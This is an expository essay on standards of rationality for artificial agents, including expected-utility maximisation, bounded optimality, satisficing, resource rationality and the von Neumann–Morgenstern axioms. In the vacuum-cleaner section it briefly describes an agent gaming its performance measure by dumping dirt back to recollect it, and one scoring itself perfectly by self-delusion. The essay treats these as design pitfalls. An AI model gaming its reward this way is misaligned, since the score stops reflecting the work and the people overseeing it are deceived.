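# When can an artificial agent be called rational?

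## What it means to call an agent rational

People in artificial intelligence, philosophy and economics use the word "rational" to judge what an agent does or believes against some standard. In AI, the term "agent" usually covers anything that acts in an environment, meaning the surroundings it can sense or change. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, count worms, thermostats, companies and countries as agents. An artificial agent is a built system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Standards of rationality differ between fields and often within one, so the same behaviour can be rational by one standard and irrational by another.

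The delivery robot that Poole and Mackworth describe in *Prototypical Applications* is a good test case for rationality. It has wheels, carries packages, mail and coffee around an office, and has to make reasonable choices when its goals conflict. Suppose such a robot must bring coffee to a laboratory and takes a 70-second loop round the back of the building, although a straight corridor would get it there in 40 seconds. Was that choice rational?

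Whether a robot is rational to take a loop instead of a straight corridor depends first on its job. The loop looks like a mistake if the robot is meant to arrive as soon as possible, but it looks right if the robot is meant to avoid bumping into anybody and the corridor is full of people at that hour. Somebody has to choose the performance measure, which is the standard for scoring an agent's results. *Communication Breakdown?* (Kibble, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that lets its user pick the fastest, most fuel-efficient or most scenic route. If the user picks a different measure, the same drive can go from best to worst.

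If the measure is speed, the rational choice depends on what information the robot had. Suppose a trolley sometimes blocks the straight corridor, and a robot that meets it must turn back, so that the whole trip takes 120 seconds. If the chance of a trolley is p, the straight corridor takes 40 + 80p seconds on average, which is more than the 70 seconds for going round when p is above 0.375. A robot whose information implies a chance of one half should therefore go round, even though it will lose 30 seconds if the corridor turns out to be clear. Real robots constantly face this kind of uncertainty. The delivery robot in Poole and Mackworth's *Agent Design Space*, for example, has such limited sensors that it can't be sure where it is or who is behind the doors from a look down a corridor.

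Whether an agent's choice is rational also depends on how long it had to decide. Poole and Mackworth note that a robot about to run into a person can't spend long working out the ideal way around, and that a quick, imperfect move followed by a correction may be better. They illustrate the trade-off with an anytime algorithm, a procedure that always has some answer ready and improves it the longer it runs. In their example, the penalty for waiting grows in proportion to the time spent. Once they subtract it from the quality of the answer, the best time to stop computing is after about 2.5 time units, and past 4.3 units the agent would have done better to act on its first guess. A robot that found the loop first and set off at once may therefore do better than one that stayed in the kitchen until it had worked out the shortest path. However, an agent usually doesn't know how much it would gain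 from a little more computing, and working that out takes time as well.

### Response pattern and constitution

A single trip shows very little about a robot. One that detours around a blocked corridor may take the same route every morning, even when the corridor is clear. Most judgements of rationality concern the response pattern, meaning what a system does, or would do, across the range of inputs it could meet. In *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth depict the agent as a black box whose action at any moment depends on its prior knowledge, stimuli, past experience, goals and abilities, without specifying what goes on inside the box.

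What goes on inside an agent is part of its constitution, which covers both its material, such as silicon, nerve tissue or brass gears, and its internal organisation, meaning which parts store what and which steps lead from a sensor reading to a turn of the wheels. Each can vary without the other. The same route-planning program can run on chips made of different materials. Two robots with identical chips can also send the same commands to their wheels for every input, although one searches a map for the quickest path and the other uses a lookup table, which stores a ready-made response to every possible input. Kibble notes that if-then rules of the kind that drive a simple "reflex" agent could take the form of such a table. More elaborate agents keep a model of the world, pursue goals, or compare ways of reaching a goal by the resources they use.

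The arguments also treat material and organisation differently. Poole and Mackworth describe human decisions as computation in "wetware" and a computer's as computation in "hardware", which suggests that the material matters little, though they leave open whether all intelligent agents are computational. The philosopher John Searle, as Kibble reports him, holds that both the architecture and the physical make-up of digital computers prevent them from having intentionality, meaning states that are about something. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked whether only their origin prevents computers from being rational, but declined to answer. Origin is a matter of history, so two robots could be alike in every part and still have different origins.

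The main dispute starts with whether an observer can call a system rational based on its pattern of responses alone. Poole and Mackworth answer yes for the related notion of intelligence. They write that an agent is "judged solely by how it acts", and they find it arguable that intelligence cannot be faked, because acting intelligently is being intelligent. In philosophy, a well-known starting point for the same answer is Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

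In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call a system rational in a "deflationary" sense if it does what it is supposed to do. They contrast this with a "representational" sense, in which behaviour is rational only if it arises in the proper way from internal states, such as beliefs, that represent the world. A system could behave very intelligently without being rational in the representational sense if some quite different mechanism produced the behaviour.

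The two camps disagree about what rationality is, which is a separate question from what counts as evidence for it. Someone who thinks rationality depends only on an agent's inner organisation can still treat behaviour as evidence of that organisation, even strong evidence.

Some of the disagreement may also come from people using the word for different purposes. Kibble takes three from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez: guiding an agent's choice of action, assessing that choice (including how the agent gathered its information), and explaining or predicting what the agent does. The response pattern is probably enough for an engineer buying route software, but an engineer who wants to explain why the robot went round also needs to know how it chose the route, because a map search and a lookup table are different explanations of the same trip. Bermúdez thinks a satisfactory theory of rationality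 must serve all three purposes, and that decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice, can't serve them all at once.

### Irrational and arational

Before asking whether a system is rational, one has to ask whether the norms of rationality apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues use a toaster as their example of something arational, meaning that these norms don't apply to it, so it isn't irrational even when it burns the bread. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, because the norms do apply to people and contradictory beliefs violate them.

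What it means to call an agent rational depends partly on the dispute about behaviour. *Agent Design Space* describes even a thermostat as having two "belief states", off and heating, and says it ought to be heating when the room is cold. If it heats a hot room, it fails the only standard it has. On the representational notion, that thermostat is broken rather than irrational.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models (neural networks trained to continue text) can be judged rational or irrational, while others can't. They start from the idea that a false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as a head chef. If a model is trained only to predict text, its internal states work as they should when the predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true. The training text also contradicts itself, so requiring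 those states to be consistent would interfere with predicting it. But if people then reward the model for truthful answers, being true can become part of the function of its internal states, and a contradiction among them is then a failure. On this account, further training can take a network from arational, meaning neither rational nor irrational, to irrational without changing what it is made of.

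Hofweber and colleagues take for granted that the internal states represent the world at all, and they admit that human raters can only reward what they themselves believe is true.

The decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa offers a quite different way to decide to whom the norms apply. As Besold and Uckelman (2018) report in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*, he defines a way of behaving as rational for a decision maker who, after seeing an analysis of it, does not wish to change it. An analysis that a person is unable to follow therefore cannot show that the person is irrational. This rule is humane for people but gives odd results for machines. A delivery robot that cannot take in an analysis of its routes could never count as irrational, however bad the routes were, and the definition alone doesn't settle whether the robot is rational or arational.

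### Belief, action and fit

An agent's beliefs and actions should be judged separately. Besold and Uckelman cite the psychologist Keith Stanovich, for whom epistemic rationality concerns how well beliefs match the structure of the world, and instrumental rationality concerns getting what one most wants with the resources one has. The robot described earlier put the chance of a trolley at one half. If its own records show a trolley on 2 mornings out of 100, that estimate is bad, but the loop is still the right choice given the estimate. A second robot might correctly put the chance at 0.02 and still choose poorly by taking the loop, when the straight corridor would be faster, at 41.6 seconds on average. Both robots take the loop, so someone watching a single trip could not tell them apart.

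Philosophers also distinguish structural from substantive rationality. An agent is structurally rational if its attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, fit together, and substantively rational if it responds properly to the reasons there are. Kiesewetter and Worsnip (2023), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but doesn't intend to get on it. Something is wrong with that combination whether or not the groceries are worth having. Someone who plans to bet their life savings on a horse may have attitudes that fit together perfectly, but the plan is substantively irrational because the reasons against the bet are so strong.

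A judge needs different information in the two cases. To find a structural fault, the judge must know the agent's attitudes but not its situation, and needn't decide which attitude is the bad one. Kiesewetter and Worsnip imagine a man who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal and an anarcho-capitalist would disagree about which belief he should drop, but they could agree that the two clash. Similarly, a tester could mark down a robot that holds both "the corridor is clear" and "the corridor is blocked" without checking the corridor. This makes testing machines easier, because the tester doesn't need to know the correct answers. But the robot must have attitudes for the test to apply, so the question about arational systems arises again.

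Not everyone accepts that both kinds count as rationality. In a case from the philosopher John Broome, Lois doesn't know that the fish in front of her contains salmonella. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but she isn't irrational if she eats it. Broome and some others conclude that rationality concerns only how one's attitudes fit together. Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it requires a response only to the reasons one's evidence makes available, so Lois may well be substantively rational when she eats. The robot that goes round an empty corridor is in much the same position as Lois.

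Some philosophers have also tried to derive structural rationality from substantive rationality, arguing that if attitudes clash, at least one of them must go against the agent's reasons. Kiesewetter and Worsnip describe a counterexample that uses credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Suppose the evidence for a claim permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61. It then permits either 0.40 or 0.39 for the claim's negation. An agent with 0.61 for the claim and 0.40 for its negation has two permissible credences that add up to 1.01, which breaks the rules of probability. Some epistemologists deny that evidence is ever this permissive, but if it is, fit between attitudes seems to be a separate requirement.

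### Where the standard for machines comes from

Besold and Uckelman argue that rationality is a norm for both people and machines, but that the norm has a different source in each case. For people, it prescribes how they ought to reason, and they often fall short. Experiments by the psychologist Peter Wason cast doubt on how well people follow classical logic, and Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people break the rules of probability. Builders of AI want machines that people can understand and work with comfortably, and human reasoning is the only commonly acknowledged example of rationality to copy. Besold and Uckelman argue that a machine that reasoned perfectly wouldn't reason like a person, so it would unsettle people and almost certainly fail the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. The norm for machines therefore comes from a description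 of how people actually reason, including their errors.

Besold and Uckelman's account works only for machines whose builders want them to reason like people, as they more or less concede. They exclude pocket calculators and admit that the account leaves out projects such as AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect reasoner. They also note that the evidence is inconsistent for the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel at machines that are almost human. The delivery robot fits their argument badly. People in the corridor need to be able to predict its path, but it's hard to see why anyone would want it to misjudge the odds of meeting a trolley as people do.

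They also object to the habit in AI of equating rationality with maximising utility, a numerical score for how good an outcome is. They argue that if maximising utility becomes the norm for good conduct, nobody could act rationally but unethically, so they would rather call agents that maximise utility "ethical". This argument seems hasty, because a route can be the best one for getting coffee to the laboratory without being morally good.

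### Four standards

Four standards of rationality recur in work on artificial agents. Under the first, best action, a rational agent acts to maximise the expected value of its performance measure, a definition Kibble reports from a leading AI textbook. The second, best use of limited computation, also takes into account the time and memory the agent uses to decide. In one version, bounded optimality, the agent must run the program that does best among all those its machine can run. The third, consistent choice, requires only that an agent's choices could all serve a single set of preferences. Economists check this with a test called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), which a robot that prefers to take every cup to the wrong floor could pass. The fourth, consistent belief revision, requires that an agent's credences fit together at any one time and change in the right way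 as new evidence comes in.

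## Rationality as the best action, and as the best use of limited computation

The best-known definition of a rational agent in AI comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The chapter defines an agent as rational if it responds to every possible sequence of inputs, called percepts, with the action that it can expect to score highest on its performance measure, given the evidence in those percepts and any knowledge it started with. Whether an action is rational therefore depends on the performance measure, the agent's prior knowledge of its environment, the actions it can perform, and its percepts so far.

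Russell and Norvig's example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. The robot senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, and it can move left, move right or suck. It sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. Suppose it earns a point for each clean square at each of 1,000 time steps, it knows the layout, and clean squares stay clean. They claim that no other agent can then expect a higher score, so the robot is rational.

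The same rule becomes irrational if the performance measure also takes away a point for every move. Both squares are clean after a few steps, but the robot keeps moving back and forth, earning one point per step instead of the two it would earn by standing still. If the robot doesn't know the layout, it has to explore, and if dirt can come back, it has to check the squares from time to time.

Choosing the performance measure is difficult. If the robot is scored on how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, it can maximise its score by repeatedly cleaning the floor and dumping the dirt back on it. Russell and Norvig advise scoring what one wants in the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. They also warn against letting the agent score itself, because it could then reach a perfect score by deluding itself.

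### Expected and actual results

An agent is rational under this definition if it does what gives the best expected result, even when something else would have turned out better, as with the delivery robot that goes round a corridor which turns out to be clear. Russell and Norvig set the standard this way because nobody could design an agent that always takes the action that turns out best, since it would have to know the future.

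Avoidable ignorance doesn't make an action rational, though. Someone who steps into a busy road without looking doesn't see the approaching truck, but looking first has a better expected result than crossing on so little information. A rational agent therefore gathers information when that is worth the effort, and learns from what it finds. Russell and Norvig contrast such an agent with the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, even after dozens of such interruptions.

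All of this concerns how an agent responds to what it perceives. Russell and Norvig describe an agent's behaviour by its agent function, which pairs every possible sequence of percepts with an action. An experimenter could in principle write this function down as a table by trying all the sequences. A rational agent is one whose table has the right entries, whatever program produces them. Of the four items on their list, only prior knowledge isn't plainly visible from outside, since an observer may have to look at the agent's design to find out what its builders put in.

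The definition doesn't account for the time an agent needs to find the best action, but a robot about to run into somebody has very little time to decide.

### Perfect, calculative and metalevel rationality

Russell had already worked on this gap with the computer scientist Devika Subramanian. Their paper *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) compares four standards for an AI system and rejects three.

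A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant so as to maximise its expected utility, given the information it has. If *f* is an agent function and **E** is a set of environments, each with a probability, then *V*(*f*, **E**) is the utility of what happens when an agent follows *f*, averaged over those environments by their probabilities. The perfectly rational agent follows the function with the highest value:

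$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{f} V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

In this formula the designer supplies the probabilities, so even prior knowledge can be specified without inspecting the agent's internals. But nothing in the formula represents a machine, so the maximum ranges over every conceivable function, including functions that no machine could compute in time. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a standard personal computer that plays chess against grandmasters under tournament rules. The best function makes the move with the highest expected points, in time, at every turn. No program on that computer can do this. A program could search every position to the end of the game and then choose correctly, but it would lose on the clock before it finished searching.

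A calculatively rational agent eventually returns the action that would have been right when it began to deliberate. The exhaustive chess program meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian say it takes perhaps 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, which makes the standard nearly worthless in practice. They think a lot of AI theory aimed for this standard anyway, and that people who had to build working systems ignored the theory and used trial and error.

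Metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality in 1971, means maximising expected utility with deliberation costs taken into account. A chess program of this kind would examine whichever lines of play lead it to the best move it could find in the time available. But working out which lines those are uses up some of that time. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best deliberation is often harder than choosing the best move. Approximations such as limiting how far ahead a chess program looks do work well, but there is no reason to suppose that they are optimal.

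Perfect rationality means choosing the best of all actions, and metalevel rationality means choosing the best of all deliberations. Both definitions are flawed because they don't require that a program exist that could produce the chosen action or deliberation.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian's remedy is to choose among programs, because a program is the thing that a designer controls. A machine *M* can run some finite set of programs, written 𝓛<sub>*M*</sub>. Each program *l* makes the machine behave in a certain way, and this behaviour includes the moments when the machine does nothing because it is still computing. *V*(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the expected utility of that behaviour. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

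$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

In words, no other program that the machine could run would do better on average in those environments. At least one program always meets this standard, because the machine can run only a finite number of programs. A chess computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament conditions. Nobody knows which one, as Russell and Subramanian acknowledge.

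The change from *f* to *l* replaces what is computable with what is feasible. A function is computable if some program eventually produces its output. It is feasible on *M* only if some program produces the output on *M* at the right moment, which is a much stricter condition.

Russell and Subramanian are otherwise close to the behavioural view. They write that what matters "in the first instance" is what an agent does, not whether it thinks at all. Their formula scores a program only by the behaviour it causes, so a lookup table that fits in the robot's memory gets the same score as a map search that sends the same commands at the same times. The designer chooses the utility function, and the agent needn't represent it. Russell and Subramanian call this a "machine-dependent standard of rationality" because a program is compared only with others that can run on the same machine. Two decades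 later, Russell (2016), in *Rationality and Intelligence*, still proposed it as the best candidate for a precise notion of intelligence.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian were able to prove which program was best for one simple kind of task. Their example is a simulated mail sorter that reads the zip code on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. The machine has several neural networks for reading zip codes. Each network has a run time *t* and a quality *q*, which is the expected reward for acting on its answer. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When a signal indicates that the next letter is about to arrive, the machine acts on the answer of the finished network with the highest *q*.

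The best list depends on the time pressure. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the single best network that finishes before it. If each second of run time reduces the answer's value by a fixed amount *c*, the machine should run the single network with the highest *q* − *ct*. A list of several networks becomes useful when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose there are three networks, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The 7-second network alone finishes in time only 3 times out of 10, for an expected quality of 0.21. If the machine runs the 2-second network and then the 5-second one, it has an answer of quality 0.2 between seconds 2 and 7 and one of quality 0.5 after that. The expected quality is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no other list does better.

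With many networks, a designer can't try every list by hand. Russell and Subramanian show that there is always a best list that orders the networks by increasing quality, and they give a method that builds such a list from shorter ones. For *n* networks, the number of steps grows in proportion to *n*² times the networks' total run time.

The simulated sorter had 40 networks, with run times from 1 to 40 units and accuracy that rose quickly with run time before levelling off. The simulation compared the optimal list with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, one choosing a network that finishes in time for half of the letters and the other a network that finishes in time for 90%. The optimal list and the best single network both did best at about 6 letters a minute, where the optimal list did about 7% better on the same hardware. This was mainly because it rejected fewer letters,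 since a short network had usually produced an answer by the time the next letter came. More irregular gaps between letters hardly affected its performance.

This is a very small world, and the designer knows the quality and run time of every network in advance. Russell and Subramanian relax that assumption a little by considering a designer who has to learn the networks from examples. The finished program will then very probably fall short of the best one by at most ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>. Here ε is the most by which a learned network falls below the best possible network of the same run time, and ε<sub>q</sub> is the largest error in estimating a network's quality.

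### Asymptotic bounded optimality

For richer sets of programs, strict bounded optimality is probably out of reach, as Russell and Subramanian admit. They therefore borrow an idea from the theory of algorithms, where researchers care about how fast the running time grows with the size of a problem and ignore constant factors. A program *l* is asymptotically bounded-optimal on *M* if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*<sub>0</sub> such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every level of complexity *n* above *n*<sub>0</sub>,

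$$V^{*}(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \;\geq\; V^{*}(l', M, n, \mathbf{E})$$

Here *kM* is the same machine made *k* times faster, or with *k* times the memory, and *V*\* is a program's lowest value across environments of complexity *n*. The program passes if, for some fixed *k*, its worst case on *kM* is at least as good as every rival's worst case on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. An average-case version compares expected values and leaves out *n*.

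The slack lets a designer do without some information. Suppose nobody knows what kind of deadline the three networks from the earlier example will face. The designer can take the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds and run them one after another. These programs run no network, the 2-second network, the 2-second network again, and the 7-second network, respectively. On a machine four times as fast, the combined program has the 0.2 answer after half a second and the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, so it is never behind the best list on the original machine. A machine at most four times as fast is therefore enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

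### Satisficing and resource rationality

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had objected to perfect rationality forty years earlier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he wanted economists to replace their all-calculating "economic man" with a kind of rationality that organisms could manage with the information and computing power they have. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least 5 dollars. If every payoff of the second gamble is between 5.50 and 9.75 dollars, this person takes it without looking at the other five.

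Russell and Subramanian criticize Simon's work for giving no general method for designing a decision maker, though they say it describes many real ones well. For some problems, however, the threshold for "good enough" follows from the cost of inspecting options. Suppose each new option is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 25 cents, inspecting one costs 1 cent, and there are always more. If the best option so far is worth *a* cents, inspecting another improves on it by (25 − *a*)²/50 cents on average. The agent should keep looking as long as this is more than 1 cent, so it should accept anything worth about 18 cents or more. If each inspection costs 4 cents, the threshold falls to about 11 cents.

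Satisficing can thus be the best policy once we count the resources used in looking. Lieder and Griffiths cite a proof that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is bounded-optimal for certain problems in which gathering information uses resources. Lieder (2020), in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, describes a search algorithm that found such a strategy without any hint. The task was to choose among bets, where each payoff cost about 1 cent to process and none was above 25 cents. The strategy looked only at each bet's payoff for the most probable outcome and stopped at the first payoff of about 16 cents or more. Lieder and his colleagues then tested people, who used this strategy very often in the environments where it was best.

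Lieder and Griffiths generalise from such cases to what they call resource rationality. They start from bounded optimality, but with a brain in place of a computer and a whole lifetime as the task. If a life divides into separate episodes, each decision can be judged on its own, provided that it is charged for the time and effort it takes away from later ones. The resource-rational way of deciding is then

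$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B}\; \mathbb{E}\big[u(\text{result})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)\big]$$

*H*<sub>*B*</sub> is the set of heuristics, or simple methods of deciding, that the brain *B* can carry out. The cost of a heuristic *h* depends on how long it runs (*t*<sub>*h*</sub>), which mental resources it uses (*ρ*), and what those resources would be worth in other uses (*λ*). Both averages are conditional on what the agent has observed of its situation. Lieder also gives a shorter form, in which the agent maximises its expected reward minus *γ* times the expected time, where *γ* is the value of a unit of time. This is the same calculation as the mail sorter's *q* − *ct*.

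Lieder and Griffiths developed this account for people, but its formula isn't specific to brains, and researchers have also built the idea into general models of decision makers. Benthall and Lujan (2026) note in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that a standard model of decisions under uncertainty assumes the agent forms its beliefs rationally from what it has seen. In their own model, the decision problem can include how the agent forms its memories, so the resources used to remember something are weighed like any others.

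### The same rule on two machines

Suppose the delivery robot from the first section has two rules for judging whether a corridor is clear. The quick rule is right 80% of the time and takes 1 second. The thorough rule is right 95% of the time and takes 10 seconds. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each second of delay subtracts 0.02. The table also shows the results on a machine that runs both rules ten times faster.

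| | Quick rule | Thorough rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 0.80 − 0.02 × 1 = **0.78** | 0.95 − 0.02 × 10 = **0.75** |
| Ten times faster | 0.80 − 0.02 × 0.1 = **0.798** | 0.95 − 0.02 × 1 = **0.93** |

If these are the only two rules available, the robot should use the quick rule on the original machine and the thorough rule on the machine that is ten times faster. The task, the percepts and the penalty for delay are the same in both rows. The two rules tie at a speed-up of 1.2, and above that the thorough rule does better.

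Even a complete record of behaviour, timing included, doesn't show whether a robot is rational by this standard. Suppose the fast robot runs the quick rule and then idles for 0.9 seconds before it moves. It now gives the same answers as the slow robot, at the same moments, for every input, and both score 0.78. That is the best the slow robot's machine allows, but the fast robot could have scored 0.93. To tell which robot is rational, an observer has to know what else each machine could have run, which is a fact about its constitution.

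This is a problem for anyone who thinks the response pattern alone determines whether an agent is rational but also wants a standard that real agents can meet. They could return to perfect rationality, which doesn't depend on the machine the agent runs on. Real agents can meet that standard in a world as simple as the vacuum cleaner's, because finding the best action takes almost no computing. In chess, no computer or grandmaster would count as rational.

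In the formula, though, an agent's constitution matters only through the programs *M* can run and what each does on it, including how long it takes. If the slow robot's computer were made of brass gears that ran the same programs at the same speed, every number in the table would stay the same. Someone who thinks material is irrelevant can therefore accept bounded optimality without giving up that view. Inner organisation matters somewhat more, since memory and the set of basic operations limit what a machine can run. Even so, the standard doesn't require the agent to have beliefs or to reach its answer by reasoning.

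The asymptotic version is more lenient about the slow machine. The thorough rule would match the quick rule's 0.78 there if the machine were about 1.18 times faster, so it also passes under the average-case definition. On the fast machine the quick rule still fails, because no speed-up can lift it above 0.80 and the thorough rule already scores 0.93. This division seems sensible, because a robot running the thorough rule on a slow machine needs only a slightly better computer, while one running the quick rule on a fast machine needs a different program.

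One might also deny that limits should affect the standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* distinguishes theories that treat cognitive limits as irrelevant to how one ought to reason from theories that make room for them. Much of the dispute is over the principle that "ought implies can", which means that nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. Someone who rejects the principle for rationality can say that both robots fall short and that the slow one merely has an excuse. The dispute makes no practical difference to an engineer choosing between programs, because the same program scores best on the machine either way.

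### Deciding how long to decide

An older objection is that limits on computation lead to a regress. An agent with limited computation has to decide how much to think. That decision also takes thought, so the agent has to decide how much thought to give to it, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022) treats this regress as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality.

The regress is a serious problem for metalevel rationality, which requires the agent to find the best deliberation for each decision as it comes up. Bounded optimality avoids the regress because the agent only has to run the best program, not work out that it is the best. Some programs include a step of thinking about how long to think, and the formula scores that step by its results, like any other.

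Suppose that half of the time somebody is waiting for the robot's coffee, and each second of delay lowers the score by 0.02. The rest of the time nobody is waiting, and each second lowers it by only 0.001. On the slow machine, always using the quick rule scores about 0.79 on average, and always using the thorough rule scores 0.845. A third program first checks whether anybody is waiting and then picks the better rule. If the check takes 1 second, this program scores about 0.85, so thinking about how long to think is just worth it. If the check takes 2 seconds, the score falls to about 0.84, and the robot would do better to use the thorough rule every time. Comparing the average scores is enough to show this, without a further level of deliberation.

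Something still has to find the program, and Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of this for people, who never have to solve the resource-rationality formula in their heads. Similarly, Lieder's model of how people choose between strategies learns from experience to predict the reward of each strategy and the time it will take. It bases these predictions on a few features of the problem, so the choice itself takes only one simple calculation. In Lieder's experiments, people who at first thought too little or too much learned to correct this.

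Lieder and Griffiths concede that evolution and learning are limited too, so people's heuristics probably won't be perfectly resource-rational. Designers have the same problem, because they can't search 2 to the power of 2<sup>26</sup> programs. The regress therefore returns if bounded optimality is used as a method for designing agents. It doesn't undermine bounded optimality as a standard for judging a finished agent, because whether a program is the best one doesn't depend on anyone having worked that out.

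### Whether suitable limits can excuse anything

I think the more serious objection is that anyone can make a bad agent look optimal by describing its machine narrowly enough.

If the machine can run only one program, the agent is running the best program available, however badly it behaves. The fast robot that idles for 0.9 seconds counts as rational if someone describes it as a slow robot.

Lieder and Griffiths's method lends this charge some support. A researcher who follows it assumes certain mental limits, derives the best heuristic under those limits, and compares its predictions with what people do. If they don't match, the researcher may revise the assumed limits and repeat the process. This is a reasonable way to find out how a mind works, but if it were used to judge whether minds are rational, every mind would eventually count as rational. Lieder and Griffiths mostly present resource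 rationality as a "methodological device" for building models, whereas Lieder, in the summary of his thesis, presents it as a normative standard of human rationality. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from using the method to claiming that people really are resource-rational, and he wants the two kept completely separate.

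The reply is that limits excuse an agent's behaviour only if there is evidence for them besides that behaviour. When there is such evidence, an agent can still fail the standard. Lieder reports that in experiments on risky choice, people were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. Lieder and Griffiths cite work on quick perceptual judgements in which people gathered more evidence before answering than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy calls for, although researchers had often accused people of deciding too fast.

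An account based on limits can also make testable predictions. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they happened to have in mind beforehand. Lieder's explanation is that people adjust an estimate step by step and stop when another step isn't worth the time. If this is right, the bias should grow when saving time matters more and shrink when avoiding errors matters more. He and his colleagues confirmed both predictions in two experiments.

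Independent evidence is easier to get for computers than for brains, because an engineer can measure a machine's speed and memory directly. An engineer can check, for example, that the idling robot's processor isn't slow. But the engineer can't measure where the machine ends and the program begins. The division is obvious for a chess program on a personal computer, but less so for a language model. If the chips are the machine and the trained network is the program, the rival programs include every other network the chips could run. If the network is part of the machine, the only rivals are different instructions and settings for that same network. A model could easily be far from optimal on the first description and close to optimal on the second.

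## Rationality as consistent choice

Applying bounded optimality requires knowing what an agent is for and what counts as part of its machine. Rational choice theory, the usual account of rationality in economics, requires neither. It prescribes no goal and requires only that the agent's choices be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) calls this a minimal account of rationality because it sets aside whether the agent's desires are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable. By this standard, a delivery robot that would rather serve coffee cold than hot can be rational. It would be irrational only if its preferences were inconsistent, for example if it also preferred hot coffee to lukewarm and lukewarm coffee to cold.

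### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known version of the standard in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. The robot's straight corridor, which a trolley sometimes blocks, is one such lottery.

In the table, *L* ≽ *M* means the agent finds lottery *L* at least as good as *M*, *L* ≻ *M* means it strictly prefers *L*, and *L* ~ *M* means it is indifferent between them. The mixture *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* gives *L* with probability *p* and *N* otherwise.

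| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent can compare any two lotteries. | *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L* |
| Transitivity | If *L* is at least as good as *M*, and *M* is at least as good as *N*, then *L* is at least as good as *N*. | If *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N* |
| Continuity | If *M* ranks between *L* and *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*. | If *L* ≻ *M* ≻ *N*, then *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ~ *M* for some *p* between 0 and 1 |
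| Independence | Mixing *L* and *M* with the same lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. | *L* ≽ *M* if and only if *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≽ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*, for every *N* and every *p* above 0 |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* that ranks lotteries by their expected utility. If *L* gives outcome *o*<sub>*i*</sub> with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, and *M* gives it with probability *q*<sub>*i*</sub>, then

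$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_i p_i\,u(o_i) \;\geq\; \sum_i q_i\,u(o_i)$$

The proof also provides a way to measure *u*. Suppose the robot prefers delivering coffee on time to delivering it late, and prefers delivering it late to spilling it. If we assign on-time delivery a utility of 1 and a spill a utility of 0, and the robot is indifferent between a guaranteed late delivery and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of on-time delivery and a 1/4 chance of a spill, then late delivery has a utility of 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, since any function *au* + *b* with *a* above 0 describes the same preferences. We therefore can't use these numbers to tell whether one robot cares more about its coffee than another.

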